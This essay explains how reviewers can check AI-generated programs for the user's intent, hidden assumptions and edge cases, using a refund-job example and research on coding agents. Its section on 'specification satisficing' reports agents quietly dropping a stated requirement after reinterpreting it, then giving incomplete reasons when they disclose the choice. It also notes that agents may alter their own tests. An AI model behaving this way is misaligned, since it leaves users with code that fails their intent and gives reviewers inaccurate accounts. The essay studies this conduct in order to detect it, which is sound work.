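# What reviewers need to know to verify AI-generated programs: intent, edge cases and assumptions

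## What a reviewer has to establish about a generated program

When an AI system writes a program from a request in ordinary language, a reviewer has to decide whether the program is fit to use. The request is usually far shorter than the program. A single sentence can lead to hundreds of lines of code, and in writing them the system settles many questions that the user never raised. The reviewer therefore has to find out which questions the system settled, and how, as well as look for mistakes in the code.

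Most of these programs now come from coding agents. A coding agent is a large language model that runs in a loop with access to tools. It edits files, runs a compiler or tests, receives the results as new input and continues until it treats the task as complete. *Testing with Coding Agents* (Milanese, Salzano and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes these agents from earlier code completion assistants, which helped developers write individual lines or blocks. According to *Intent Formalization* (Lahiri, 2026), a developer in 2021 looked at each suggested line or small block before accepting it, and so remained the program's author. With agents, the developer became a supervisor and, in the loosest style of work, a consumer who never opens the code. Supervision now includes reviewing changes across several files and sessions, following long sequences of steps, and handling requests for permission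 to run commands, according to *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026). The paper cites a 2025 survey by the programmers' site Stack Overflow in which 31% of developers used agents, and a smaller follow-up from April 2026 in which 59% did.

In a shared code base, an agent's work usually arrives as a pull request, a proposed change to be inspected before anyone merges it into the main version of the software. *What Will Replace Pull Requests?* (Treude and Baltes, 2026) describes a pull request on the hosting site GitHub as a combination of a branch (a separate line of development that holds the change), a diff (a display of the lines added and removed), a discussion and a merge button. The paper cites GitHub's count of more than 17 million pull requests from agents a month in June 2026.

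Code review is the inspection of such a change by someone other than its author. Developers do it mainly to find defects, but also to spread knowledge of the code and hold changes to the project's standards. How much of the code they read varies a good deal. *How developers split roles among them and a coding agent* (2026) compares two practitioners. Ronacher has an agent review changes but also reviews code himself. Steinberger leaves most of the code unread, watches the agent's output go by and tests the result by hand. At Zed, which makes a code editor, developers of one product review changes inside their conversations with agents and open no pull requests. All of these people count as reviewers here because each has to decide whether to accept a program that an AI system wrote.

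### An invented example: the refund job

Suppose someone who runs a small ticket shop asks a coding agent to "refund every customer who was charged twice this month," and the agent returns a short Python function.

```python
def refund_double_charges(charges, today):
    seen = set()
    for charge in charges:
        if charge.time.month != today.month:
            continue
        key = (charge.customer, charge.amount)
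        if key in seen:
            refund(charge)
        else:
            seen.add(key)
```

The function takes a list of charges, oldest first, and today's date. It goes through the list and skips any charge whose month differs from today's. For each remaining charge, it pairs the customer with the amount. It refunds the charge if the same pair has come up before, and otherwise records the pair.

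The shop runs the function in December, when the list holds six charges to three customers.

| Customer | Charges | What happened | What the code does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 20 and 20, both on 3 December | The shop charged her twice for one order | Refunds the second charge |
| Ben | 20 on 5 December, 20 on 9 December | He bought two separate tickets | Refunds the second ticket |
| Cy | 35 at 23:59 on 30 November, 35 at 00:01 on 1 December | The shop charged him twice for one order | Refunds nothing |

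Ana's refund is right. Ben gets 20 back for a ticket he meant to buy. Cy is owed 35 but gets nothing, because the function skips his November charge and so treats his December charge as the first for that customer and amount. In total, the function refunds 40, but the shop owed 55. It gives no error message, and nothing in the code looks like a mistake.

### Tests, oracles and two separate questions

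The most common way to check a program is to run it. *LLM-Based Test Oracles* (2026) divides every test into four parts: an input, the program, the output and an oracle, which is whatever determines whether the output is correct. Its example is a function that should return true for leap years and returns false for 1900. To judge that answer, a reviewer has to know that a year divisible by 100 is a leap year only if it is also divisible by 400.

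Anyone can look up the rule for leap years, but there is no such rule to look up for Ben's refund. Given his two charges, the program outputs one refund of 20. Whether that is correct depends on whether Ben meant to buy two tickets and on what the shop's owner wants to happen in such a case, and two people at the shop might disagree. *Harden and Catch for Just-in-Time Assured LLM-Based Software Testing* (2025) uses "oracle" for whatever supplies the expected result of a given test on a given version of the program, and rejects as unreasonable the common assumption that each system has one true oracle. For practical purposes, it proposes to let the author of the pull request decide, whether a person or a machine. That is workable while the author is a colleague who has talked to the shop's owner, but when the author is a coding agent, the agent judges its own reading of the request.

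The oracle for the refund job depends on two questions, which engineers call verification and validation. Verification asks whether the program meets its specification, a statement of what the program must do. Validation asks whether that specification is right for the people the program serves. A specification written after the fact for the refund job could require it to ignore every charge whose month number differs from today's and, among the rest, refund each charge that has the same customer and amount as an earlier one. The function meets this specification, including in Ben's and Cy's cases.

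Lahiri compares verification methods of different strengths. Tests compare the program with the specification on finitely many inputs. Runtime checks do so on every real execution, but they catch a violation only when it occurs. A mathematical proof covers all possible inputs. None of the three establishes whether the specification is right, and according to Lahiri, only the user can judge that. *Verus-SpecGym* (2026), which concerns programs with machine-checked proofs, notes that the checker may certify an incorrect program if the specification is too weak. Even if the refund job were proved to meet the specification above, Ben would still keep his unearned 20.

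Coding agents are not comparable to compilers, according to *A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software* (2026), because an agent has to infer what the user left unspecified and may modify its own tests. Compilers translate source code into machine instructions, which programmers long ago stopped checking one by one. The case study reports that assurance moved instead to correctness proofs, standard test suites and other checks on the translation. The source code fixes what a compiler's output has to do, so the output can be verified against it. An agent that starts from "charged twice this month" has no such exact specification.

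This affects how much of code review an AI system could take over. *The End of Code Review* (2026), a position paper, argues that agents can now meet every stated goal of code review automatically and faster than people can. It leaves a few matters to human oversight, including changes whose correctness depends on requirements that no agent has access to. That exception is broad enough to include even the ten-line refund job, because the agent never learned what the owner wanted for customers like Ben.

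### Requirement, specification and domain knowledge

Pamela Zave and Michael Jackson gave these distinctions a precise form in their 1997 article "Four Dark Corners of Requirements Engineering". Its leading idea, in Zave's own account, is that requirements concern nothing except the environment, the part of the world in which the software will operate. The article separates three kinds of statement, and the University of Waterloo's *Terminology* reproduces its definitions for students:

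- A requirement, *R*, expresses how the customer wants the environment to be because of the machine (the computer with its software).
- An item of domain knowledge, *K*, describes how the environment is in any case, without the machine or in spite of it. Where nobody has confirmed it, the better name is domain assumption.
- A specification, *S*, also expresses a wish, but one that programmers can implement directly and that helps to satisfy the requirement.

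The three belong together in one formula:

*K*, *S* ⊢ *R*

The sign in the middle stands for provability. *Understanding and Modeling AI-Intensive System Development* (2021) reads the formula roughly as "if the environment behaves as described and the specification holds, then the requirement holds." Jackson's *The meaning of requirements* (1997), which uses *E* instead of *K*, states that *R* must follow from the other two with no further knowledge of the environment. Everything the argument relies on therefore has to be written down. *The Meaning of Requirements and Adaptation* (2012) explains that, for Zave and Jackson, the work on requirements is complete once someone has found a suitable *K* and *S*, and what remains is largely a technical matter of implementing *S*.

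In Jackson's example, the customer wants a lift car to come to the floor where someone has pressed a button. The software can only switch a motor on and off and read sensors, so it also depends on facts about the equipment. For example, a sensor at each floor is on whenever the car is between 8.25 inches below the floor and 0.25 inches above it, and a rising car travels a further 8 inches after the motor stops. A program that stops the motor as soon as the sensor comes on will therefore halt the car 0.25 inches below the floor. If the equipment wears and the car travels 12 inches instead of 8, the program still meets its specification, but the car halts 3.75 inches above the floor.

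To apply the model to the refund job, we have to write down a requirement. Suppose the owner wants every customer whom the shop charged a second time this month for an order already paid to get the second charge back. The specification is the one given earlier, about month numbers and repeated pairs. The job can then go wrong in three places.

The code can violate its specification. If the agent had written `key = charge.amount` and left out the customer, Ana's first charge of 20 would have made every later charge of 20 look like a repeat, and Ben would have got both his tickets free. A test that compares the program with its specification would expose the error.

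Ben's actual refund results from a false assumption in the domain knowledge. Meeting the specification satisfies the requirement only if two charges of the same amount to the same customer in one month always belong to one order, and Ben's charges did not. In *The Dangerous "All" in Specifications*, Berry and Kamsties discuss an earlier observation that some sentences about "all" cases are dangerous because they are usually untrue. They add that the dangerous ones all describe how the world is, not how someone wants it to be. The assumption about repeated charges is of this kind, and it appears nowhere in the request or the code.

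Cy's missing refund is a fault in the specification, and it can happen without anyone holding a false belief about the world. The owner may know that one charge can come just before midnight at the end of a month and its duplicate just after, but under a specification that ignores every November charge, Cy will not get the refund the owner intends.

How we classify these last two faults depends partly on what people write down. If somebody had listed "both halves of a double charge fall in the same month" as domain knowledge, Cy would refute that statement, and the fault would lie in *K*. Either way, verification finds the mistake with `charge.amount` but not the other two.

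Some requirements also depend on information the program doesn't have, so no program can guarantee them. Jackson imagines a customer who wants the lift to cancel a passenger's request if that passenger gets out early. Ordinary lift equipment cannot tell one passenger from another, so no software can guarantee this. Similarly, the refund function uses the customer, amount and time of each charge, and no program can always distinguish a double charge from a second purchase using those three facts alone. A reviewer who knows this has reason to ask what else the shop records about a charge before asking for a better rule.

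### What the reviewer has to recover

In Zave and Jackson's account, an engineer starts from the requirement, writes down the domain knowledge (*K*) and derives a specification (*S*) before anyone programs. A reviewer of generated code often starts with existing code and a one-sentence request, and *K* and *S* may not be written down anywhere. The reviewer then has to work backwards to reconstruct them, looking for three things.

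The interpretation is the reading of the request that the program implements. In the refund job, the agent took "charged twice" to mean two charges with the same customer and the same amount. Lahiri calls the difference between what a user means and what a program does the intent gap. A reviewer can begin to measure it by comparing the interpretation with what the user meant.

There are two kinds of assumptions. An implicit assumption is a choice built into the program that the user did not state and that could reasonably have gone another way, such as refunding the later charge and keeping the earlier one. A domain assumption is a claim about the world that must be true for the program to serve its purpose, such as the one Ben disproves.

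Edge-case behaviour is what the program does with inputs or situations at or beyond the limits of ordinary ones, where the right behaviour is easy to miss or still undecided. An example is Cy's two charges, two minutes apart on either side of midnight.

An agent's conversation with the user may contain traces of all this, but the reviewer does not always see them. Treude and Baltes read 50 documents in which companies, maintainers and developers discussed the pressure that agents put on pull requests. In 22 of them, the writers complained that the prompts, actions and decisions behind the code get lost. Several companies now sell tools that store the whole session next to the code. None of the 22 documents includes a test of whether such records help reviewers find defects.

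## Intent, and the interpretation a program settles on

A request is what the user wrote or said to the AI system. Intent is what the user wants the program to achieve, including points the user never mentioned or has not yet decided. But a program does one particular thing with each input, so the agent that writes it must settle on a single interpretation of the request.

Lahiri gives the example "given a list of integers, remove duplicates." For the list [1,2,3,2,4], some users would expect [1,2,3,4], which keeps one copy of each number. Others would expect [1,3,4], which removes 2 entirely because it occurs more than once. A language model typically responds with one line of Python that keeps one copy of each number. The line has no bug, and nothing in it indicates that a user could have wanted something else.

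The phrase "charged twice" in the refund request also has two readings. It can mean that the shop took money twice for one order, or only that a customer has two charges. Ben, who bought two tickets at 20 each, was charged twice only in the second sense. An agent that took the phrase to mean any two equal charges misread the owner. An agent that understood the owner but treated equal amounts as a sign of double billing made a false assumption about customers. Both would write the same function, so the reviewer can't tell from the code which mistake to correct.

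### Ambiguity, vagueness, silence and undecided intent

A request is ambiguous when it has several readings, as "remove duplicates" does. The user usually has one in mind, so a reviewer can list the readings and ask which is right.

A vague request has one meaning but no sharp boundary. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026) includes a database question that asks for the number of "quick pit stops" without giving a time limit. A two-second stop is quick and a two-minute stop is not, but the word "quick" doesn't specify where the limit falls between them. Somebody has to choose a limit before the program can count the stops.

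A request is incomplete when it leaves part of the program's behavior unspecified. For example, the owner of the ticket shop did not say whether the program should email customers about their refunds. The agent's function sends no email, which may or may not be what the owner wants.

Finally, the user may not have formed an intent at all. Suppose a customer who needs one ticket accidentally presses the "buy" button twice, and the shop sends two tickets and correctly bills for both. The shop's owner may have no view on such customers until someone describes the case, and then has to decide. Asking what the owner's request meant won't help, because the owner had no view on the case when writing it.

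Researchers who test agents on unclear requests mostly leave out cases where users have not decided what they want. Trinh and colleagues sort the 1,131 gaps in their tasks into missing information (42%), ambiguous requests (36%) and contradictory information (22%), such as a question about northern California schools that names southern ones. Every gap must have a single correct resolution. For *AM-Bench*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) start from complete task descriptions, then remove the goal, context or constraints or make them ambiguous. In both designs, the right answer is written down before the agent starts work. This makes scoring possible, but we can learn little from the results about users who are still undecided.

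### Does AI widen the intent gap?

The intent gap is older than AI, but Lahiri argues that AI widens it because agents produce code faster than people can review it, and because that code reads well, compiles and often passes a few tests even when it is wrong.

The speed of agents matters less if reviewers keep up. Some evidence on whether they do comes from *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026), which examined pull requests in public GitHub projects. In mid-2025, more than half of the merged agent-written pull requests had received no human review. By early 2026 the share had fallen to about 14%, close to the steady figure for human-written pull requests.

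This counts against the claim that developers mostly merge agents' code unchecked, at least in public projects. It doesn't refute Lahiri, because a smaller share of a fast-growing total can still mean more unread code. Reviews may also be superficial, since projects merged agents' pull requests several times faster than human ones and discussed them less per changed line. For 40.1% of agents' pull requests, the developer who had set the agent to work was the only person who examined the change, compared with 21.5% for the corresponding group of human pull requests. Agarwal and colleagues found that agents' work gets either more or less independent review than human work, depending on whether that developer counts as a reviewer or as the author. I think the developer who wrote the request may be the best person to ask about intent, but also the least likely to notice that the request can be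 read another way.

The evidence on plausibility is mostly opinion. For the main part of their study, Agarwal and colleagues collected 38,709 blog articles and Reddit threads and had language models label a random sample of 3,100 from 2025 and 2026. They then developed a causal theory of code review from the labels by hand. Many practitioners wrote that polished code lowers a reviewer's guard, while others wrote that they read AI-generated code more closely because they distrust it. The theory includes both effects, and the researchers present it as proposals for others to test. They warn that their sources over-represent vocal early adopters and vendors, and that AI may have written some of the texts.

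A careful reviewer can find a subtle bug in plausible code, but can't tell from the code alone whether it does what the user intended. If the code returns [1,2,3,4] and the user wanted [1,3,4], reading it won't reveal the mistake, because the same code would be correct for a user who wanted [1,2,3,4].

### No author to ask

A reviewer who is puzzled by a colleague's code can ask the colleague about it. Peter Naur's 1985 essay "Programming as Theory Building" explains why this helps. According to Naur, people who write a program also build a theory of it, which lets them explain how its parts relate to the real-world matters it handles, justify each part, and judge how a proposed change would fit. He held that code and documentation had failed to convey some of the most important design ideas, which stay with the programmers.

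Two recent papers apply this to agents and reach opposite conclusions. *A Literate Programming Environment for Human and Machine Agents* (2026) infers that a model cannot learn the theory, so the human programmer must build and maintain it alone. *Knowledge as Code* (2026) argues that the theory must be kept mainly in the code, because agents retain nothing between sessions, and that people can inspect and run whatever part of it is there. The refund function shows the limit of that proposal, because anyone can inspect its rule about equal amounts, but the code doesn't include the reason for the rule.

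Practitioners describe the same loss. The code arrives without a design rationale, and there is nobody to ask for one. Agarwal and colleagues label this "code opacity (lost intent)", and their theory links it to reviewers working more slowly because they have to reconstruct the intent, judging less well because they lack a standard to judge against, and losing the motivation to review properly.

A reviewer can ask the agent why it chose an interpretation, and it will answer. But an agent in a new session has only the code and whatever records exist, so it can only reconstruct the reason for the original choice. Even in the original session, an explanation written afterwards may give a justification that the agent did not use when it made the choice.

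An agent's correct account of a requirement is not proof that its program meets it. In *SWE-Clar*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) let an agent question a client about a software job, then continued from that conversation in two separate runs. In one run the agent wrote the software, and in the other it answered questions about the requirements. Across nine models, for 6.1% to 7.8% of all requirements, the agent answered correctly in one run but wrote code that failed the tests in the other. For example, GPT-5.6 Luna, an OpenAI model, correctly stated that a program should reject malformed historical data with an error but return empty results for a valid empty history. Its code converted the input to a list first, so an invalid empty dictionary became a valid empty list and caused no error. The run that answered the questions never saw the code, so the experiment did not test explanations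 given after the code was written.

Most code review happens soon after the code is written, when a human author still remembers much of the work. With old code, human and AI authors differ less, because people forget, leave the company and invent tidy reasons for old decisions. If Naur is right about documentation, anyone who has inherited an old program has had to reconstruct its intent.

A better reply is that an agent can record its choices as it makes them. People find this tedious, but an agent already produces pages of text while writing a program. The record would at least not be invented afterward. It might still omit the choices a reviewer most needs to know about, because the agent may not treat them as worth reporting.

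### Specification satisficing

Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Eliciting and Mitigating Specification Satisficing in Coding Agents*, studied how agents come to depart from requirements that the task states openly. Sometimes an agent thinks of a design that meets a requirement and then adopts another that does not, for a reason it finds acceptable. They call this specification satisficing, after Herbert Simon's term for choosing an option that is good enough. Their definition has three conditions:

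- The agent considers an implementation choice that meets the requirement under the task description.
- It later commits to another choice it has considered, one that does not meet the requirement under the task description.
- It accepts that other choice, which means that the choice does meet the requirement under the agent's own premises at that moment.

"Considers" means that the agent raises the choice as an option, and "commits" means that it decides on the choice in its reasoning or code. The definition uses Zave and Jackson's idea that whether something satisfies a requirement depends on premises. Some of the agent's premises follow from the task description, and the rest make up the agent's reason.

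Wang and Zhang distinguish four types of reason. To illustrate them, suppose the shop's owner had asked for refunds for "every customer we charged twice for one order," and the agent had first planned to compare order numbers but then decided to compare amounts.

| Type of reason | What the agent concludes | A possible reason in the refund job |
|---|---|---|
| Intended reinterpretation | The requirement has another reading, and the code meets that one | "One order" can cover everything a customer buys in a month |
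| Narrowed scope | Some situations that the requirement covers will not arise | Nobody buys two tickets at the same price in one month |
| Lowered standard | A weaker version of the requirement is good enough | It is enough to catch most double charges |
| Perceived conflict | The requirement conflicts with another one, which takes priority | The owner also said to leave the order records alone |

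The reason given for narrowing the scope is the false domain assumption behind Ben's refund. So an agent could have thought of the right rule and discarded it, and the finished function would look the same as if the agent had never thought of the rule.

Wang and Zhang's main example concerns cattrs, a Python library that converts dictionaries into typed objects. The task was to add a feature that keeps the fields of a record that convert and notes the ones that fail. A method called `refine` would then fix the failed fields with new data and preserve the converted ones. In the example, field `a` has converted, `b` and `c` have failed, and the new data has values for `a` and `b`.

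The agent, which ran on the model DeepSeek V4 Flash, first considered applying the new data only to failed fields. That would have met the requirement, but `c` would have lost its original error because the new data has no value for it. To keep that error, which the task did not require, the agent decided to merge the whole original input with the new data. This lets the new value of `a` overwrite the one the agent was supposed to preserve. In its reasoning, the agent called this "arguably not 'preserving', but likely acceptable" and then reinterpreted the requirement to fit. The code failed 2 of the 69 tests, so the agent failed the task.

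To expose such choices, Wang and Zhang built SatisFix, a method that interrupts the agent just before it writes code with a message presented as coming from the project's maintainers. The agent must list each requirement it has concluded it could handle differently from what the task states, along with its choice and its reason. It is asked to advise the maintainers on where their task description would need to change, not to say whether its choices are mistakes.

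SatisFix then tells the agent that the message did not come from the maintainers and that the task has not changed. For each choice it reported, the agent lists alternatives and plans how to check the choice. It then carries out the plan, decides whether to keep or change each choice, and completes the task. In the cattrs case, the agent reported that its merge violated a strict reading of the requirement. It went back to applying new data only to failed fields, also kept the error for `c`, and passed all 69 tests.

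In its report on the merge, the agent cited an ambiguity in the requirement and the simplicity of the design as its reasons. In the passages that Wang and Zhang quote, it does not mention the wish to keep the error, which had prompted the change of plan. So an agent can disclose a choice accurately and still give a reviewer an incomplete idea of its reasons.

On DeepSWE, a benchmark of 113 long programming tasks, SatisFix raised the share that GPT-5.6-Luna solved from 44.25% to 50.22%, averaged over four runs. Wang and Zhang also tried three established methods in which a model checks its own work. Two reached 46.24% and the third brought no gain. SatisFix also raised DeepSeek V4 Flash's score by 3.8 percentage points and Qwen3.8-27B's by 5.5. These gains are modest relative to the variation between runs (standard deviations of roughly 2 to 4 points), but all three models improved.

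Wang and Zhang then removed parts of the method, with one run of GPT-5.6-Luna for each version:

| Version | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Agent without SatisFix | 43.4% |
| Full SatisFix | 49.6% |
| Direct question, without the adviser role | 43.4% |
| Report as adviser, without the later check | 47.8% |
| Request to review the plan for mistakes | 44.2% |

When they asked the agent directly whether it had concluded that it could handle a requirement differently, the gain disappeared entirely. Their explanation is that once a developer agent has accepted a choice, it believes it has met the requirement, so it has nothing to report. An adviser can use the same information.

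If this is right, a reviewer who asks an agent "Did you depart from my request?" and hears "no" has learned little. It may be better to ask which sentences of the request would have to change to describe the program accurately. This advice is tentative, because the difference between the full method and the direct question was only seven tasks in single runs. The experiment also counted solved tasks, not disclosures, so we don't know how many departures the direct question missed.

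A long list of disclosures is not necessarily helpful either. Under SatisFix, GPT-5.6-Luna reported satisficing in 61 of the 113 tasks and DeepSeek V4 Flash in 105. These counts include cases where the agent was still undecided. Two AI systems labelled the cases, and a researcher settled only their disagreements. On the 36 tasks where DeepSeek V4 Flash reconsidered three or more satisficing choices, it solved 44.4% with SatisFix and 54.2% without. SatisFix also asks the agent only once, before coding, so it misses choices the agent makes later.

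### Asking before the code exists

SatisFix compares choices with a task description, which works only where the description is specific. The owner's one-sentence request leaves much less to check against, so the agent could ask the owner for clarification before writing anything.

Agents have been slow to ask about unclear requests. *Ambig-SWE* (Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) gave models shortened versions of 500 GitHub issues and gave the full versions to a simulated user they could question. The models of the time rarely asked that user anything unless the prompt told them to. When the prompt required questions, they performed up to 74% better than when they worked from the shortened issue alone.

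More recent models still rarely ask for clarification. Huang and colleagues tested five models from 2026 with four harnesses, the software that assembles a model's context and runs its tools. When tasks were unclear, agents asked for clarification in 8.5% to 10.7% of runs on three harnesses and in 26.6% on the fourth. The choice of harness affected this rate more than the choice of model did.

A missing goal tends to stop an agent's work, which makes it easier to notice than a missing constraint. When Huang and colleagues removed the goal, agents completed only 13.8% of the tasks, compared with 77.0% with the full description. When the researchers removed the constraints, such as a ban on reading certain files, agents completed 77.5%, but every completed run broke a constraint that the agent had not been told about. A program that runs to the end is therefore no evidence that the request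 stated all the limits that mattered to the user.

Agents also ask poor questions. In *PersonaCUABench* (2026), agents operating a computer for simulated users asked 609 questions, of which 24% were about a requirement the user had left out and 53% were about one the user had already stated. According to *Asking What Matters* (2026), a useful question must be relevant to the task's success and answerable by the user. The ticket shop's owner can say whether Ben should get his money back, but probably not which database field identifies an order. Examples can make a question easier to answer, as in TiCoder, a system Lahiri describes that asks users to accept or reject sample outputs.

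Trinh and colleagues gave agents a tool for asking questions and built tasks that agents could pass only by resolving three to five gaps in the information provided. Four models solved 67% to 85% of the software tasks when they had full information, but only 1% to 9% when information was missing and they had the tool. The drop is partly due to the rule that one unresolved gap fails the whole task, but even the best model resolved only 36% of the gaps in the software tasks. Reinforcement learning that rewarded well-aimed questions improved both a smaller model's questions and its task results, so the ability to ask good questions is at least partly trainable.

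SWE-Clar gives the clearest evidence that asking questions helps. Li and colleagues based its 100 tasks on real freelance jobs, each worth at least US$4,000. They gave a language model the complete requirements and used it to play the client. They tested two models under three conditions.

| Information available | GPT-5.6 Luna | GLM-5.3 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Initial request and files only | 6% | 5% |
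| The same, plus questions to the client before coding | 49% | 39% |
| Complete requirements from the start | 75% | 71% |

The figures are the share of tasks in which the software passed every acceptance test. Asking questions recovered more than half of the drop caused by the incomplete request. However, the agents had instructions to clarify the important details, so these results show how much asking can help, but not how often agents would ask on their own.

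The timing of questions also mattered. When Li and colleagues let the agents alternate between coding and asking, the scores fell to 26% and 13%. They suggest that the agents confused outdated assumptions with current requirements as answers and code revisions piled up. Trinh and colleagues used tasks whose gaps become apparent only as the agent works. In their database tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 found 61% of the gaps when it could explore the database and 11% when it had only the task text. The two results seem to conflict, but they are compatible if an agent explores first, asks next and writes code last, because the agents in SWE-Clar could inspect the supplied files before questioning the client.

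None of these experiments compares a question before coding with a disclosure afterwards. A question can keep the agent from building the wrong program, but only if the agent foresees the problem and the user knows the answer. A disclosure comes after the program exists, when changes take more work, but it can show the owner a concrete result, such as Ben's refund, which may lead an undecided owner to form a view.

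Questions alone will not be enough. Across the nine models in SWE-Clar, agents ended their conversations with an average of 46% to 66% of the initially hidden requirements not fully disclosed. The agents could infer some of these from the supplied files. For the others, they still had to choose what the code would do, and the client would learn of that choice only if the agent explained it or the client examined the program.

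## Assumptions the program makes without saying so

A practitioner quoted in *The EPIC Framework for Spec-Driven Development* (Claudino, Xing and colleagues, 2026) describes a coding agent as "making a decision even if I don't." According to the paper, once the code is written, it is hard to tell which assumptions the developer made and which the agent made.

To look for such decisions, a reviewer needs to know what counts as one. Wu (2026), in *AssumptionMiner*, defines an implicit assumption as a statement that meets three conditions:

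- The prompt does not state it.
- The code behaves as if it were true.
- At least one alternative would also satisfy the prompt but would produce meaningfully different code.

"Meaningfully different" means that the program's observable behaviour changes on at least one input that the prompt does not rule out. The refund job makes such an assumption about failed refunds. Its loop doesn't catch errors, so if the payment provider rejects one refund and `refund` raises an error, the function stops and customers later in the list don't get their refunds. The owner's request also allows a program that notes the failure and continues.

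### Hard cases for the definition

The definition excludes some choices that no user would care about, such as naming the set `seen`, because any other name would give the same refunds. Other trivial choices still count as assumptions. The function sends each refund as soon as it finds a repeated charge, but it could instead have collected all the refunds and sent them in alphabetical order. An observer could tell the two apart, but the shop's owner would hardly care. A reviewer can therefore use the definition to decide whether something is an assumption, but needs a separate reason to spend time on it.

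Project conventions are harder to classify. Suppose the shop's other programs write every refund to a log, and the agent's function does the same. The owner did not ask for a log, and a function without one would satisfy the request, so the log is an implicit assumption if we read the definition literally. We can avoid this by counting the shop's conventions as part of the prompt, and AssumptionMiner, the system that Wu built around the definition, accepts a style guide as extra input. But a style guide covers only written conventions. If the agent inferred the convention from three old files, it also assumed that those files show how the shop wants things done now, and a reviewer may want to know that.

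A library can also force a choice. Suppose a payment library can refund only whole charges. If the owner requires that library, the agent has no alternative, so refunding only whole charges is not an implicit assumption. If the agent picked the library, that choice is an implicit assumption, and the limit on refunds comes with it. *The Impact of Configuring Agentic AI Coding Tools on Build-vs-Buy Decisions* (2026), the protocol for a planned study, proposes to measure what share of newly added libraries an agent names in its reply. The hypothesis is that agents will omit some even when explicitly told to list them all. The owner would not learn about the limit on refunds even from a complete list.

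### Design choices and domain assumptions

A reviewer can see from the code what the program does after a failed refund, but may have to ask the owner whether that design choice is the right one.

Domain assumptions concern the world outside the program. The refund job is correct only if every charge in the list has settled, meaning the money has reached the shop. A card payment can stay pending and then lapse. If Ana's second charge did that, the function would refund her 20 that she never paid. A reviewer can see that the function does not check for settlement, but cannot tell from the code whether the list ever contains pending charges, because that depends on how the payment provider compiles it.

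The job also assumes that repeating a refund call does no harm. The set `seen` is empty at the start of every run, so if the owner runs the function on 20 December and again on 31 December, it calls `refund` for Ana's second charge both times. The provider might harmlessly ignore the second call, or it might pay Ana again. It might also reject the call with an error, which would stop the function before it reached customers whom the shop charged twice after 20 December. The code is the same in all three cases, so the reviewer can find out which one applies only from the provider's documentation or a trial refund.

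These domain assumptions are closely related to design choices. If the list includes the status of each charge, the agent could have skipped the pending ones, so "every charge has settled" meets Wu's definition. If the list has no such field, no function that uses only this list could check whether a charge has settled. The agent then had no alternative, so the definition no longer applies, but the owner still needs to know about the assumption. A reviewer who lists only choices that could have gone differently will miss the domain assumptions that the program could not avoid.

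### Ariane 501

A domain assumption contributed to the loss of the first Ariane 5 rocket, one of the best-known software failures. On 4 June 1996, about 40 seconds after the start of its flight sequence, the rocket veered off its path, broke up and exploded. The Ariane 5 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) traces the loss to the inertial reference system, which measures the rocket's attitude and movements. The rocket carried two of these units, one as a backup, with identical hardware and software and practically the same design as on Ariane 4.

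The software in each unit calculated a value called horizontal bias, which is related to the rocket's horizontal velocity. It converted this value from a 64-bit floating-point number to a 16-bit signed integer, which cannot hold a number above 32,767. Early in its flight, Ariane 5 reached much higher horizontal velocities than Ariane 4, and the value became too large to convert. This caused an error, and the unit shut down its processor, as its specification required after any such error. The backup unit had stopped for the same reason in the previous 72-millisecond data cycle. The main computer then treated diagnostic data from the failed unit as flight data and swung the engine nozzles to their limits. The rocket turned so sharply that aerodynamic forces began to tear it apart, which triggered its self-destruct system.

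The engineers had found seven variables whose conversion could fail and had protected four of them. They left the other three unprotected because the computer had a workload limit of 80% and because they reasoned that the values were either physically limited or had a large margin of safety. Their reasoning was wrong for horizontal bias. The board found no evidence that anyone had used trajectory data to check that reasoning, and the project's partners had agreed to leave Ariane 5's trajectory out of the unit's requirements.

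A reviewer of the source code could have seen that some conversions had protection and others did not, but the board found no reference to a justification in the code. Although partners at several contractual levels had agreed to the assumption, the board wrote that the large amount of documentation left it "essentially obscured, though not deliberately, from any external review."

The calculation that failed aligned the unit before lift-off and had no purpose in flight. On Ariane 4, it kept running for a while after lift-off so that the crew could restart the countdown quickly after a late hold. Ariane 5 had a different preparation sequence and did not need this, but the project kept the feature, presumably because nobody wanted to change software that worked. An agent that copies a working function into a new project can carry over an old assumption in the same way.

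A comment next to the conversion might not have saved the rocket, because a reviewer would also have needed to know the new trajectory. The Ariane 5 Inquiry Board wanted every mission-critical device to come with a declaration of its operating limits, which would have shown the conflict with Ariane 5's trajectory. A ground test with simulated flight data would also have exposed the failure. The board found that the project's reviews contributed to the failure because reviewers had not fully analysed the software's limits.

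### Extracting assumptions from code

To check an assumption, a reviewer first has to find it. In March 2025, *Interacting with AI Reasoning Models* (2025) still listed the extraction of implicit assumptions from a model's reasoning as an open research question. AssumptionMiner extracts them from the finished code instead:

1. A language model writes code from the prompt.
2. A model receives the prompt and the code. It lists every design decision that the prompt does not require and names a realistic alternative to each.
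3. The model turns its list into records. Each record has an identifier, a category, a description, a reason for the choice, the alternatives, a confidence between 0 and 1, and a severity of low, medium or high.
4. An ordinary program links each record to lines of code. It parses the code into a syntax tree, searches the parts of the tree that suit the record's category for words from the record, and narrows the result to a few lines where it can.
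5. The developer confirms the record, edits it or picks one of the alternatives. After a change, a model rewrites the linked lines and leaves the rest of the program alone.

For the refund job, a record might have the category "error policy", the description "the job stops at the first refund that fails", the alternative "note the failure and continue", and a link to the line that calls `refund`. When an assumption comes from missing code, such as a check for settlement that the program doesn't make, it is harder to link because there is no line to link to.

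In the published procedure, a separate call extracts the records from the finished code, so the reason given in a record is a reconstruction. Wu, however, says the model produces the records together with the code.

Wu sorts assumptions into six categories, which came from a study of 30 code samples. Most programs have assumptions in several categories.

| Category | What it covers | Share of tasks with at least one | Share of all assumptions |
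|---|---|---|---|
| Input validation | What the caller guarantees about the input | 86% | 30% |
| Error policy | How the program signals failure | 81% | 25% |
| Performance | Choice of algorithm and data structure | 76% | 22% |
| Data format | Form of the result | 75% | 21% |
| Persistence | Where and how the program stores data | 4% | 1% |
| Security | Passwords, encryption, access control | 3% | 1% |

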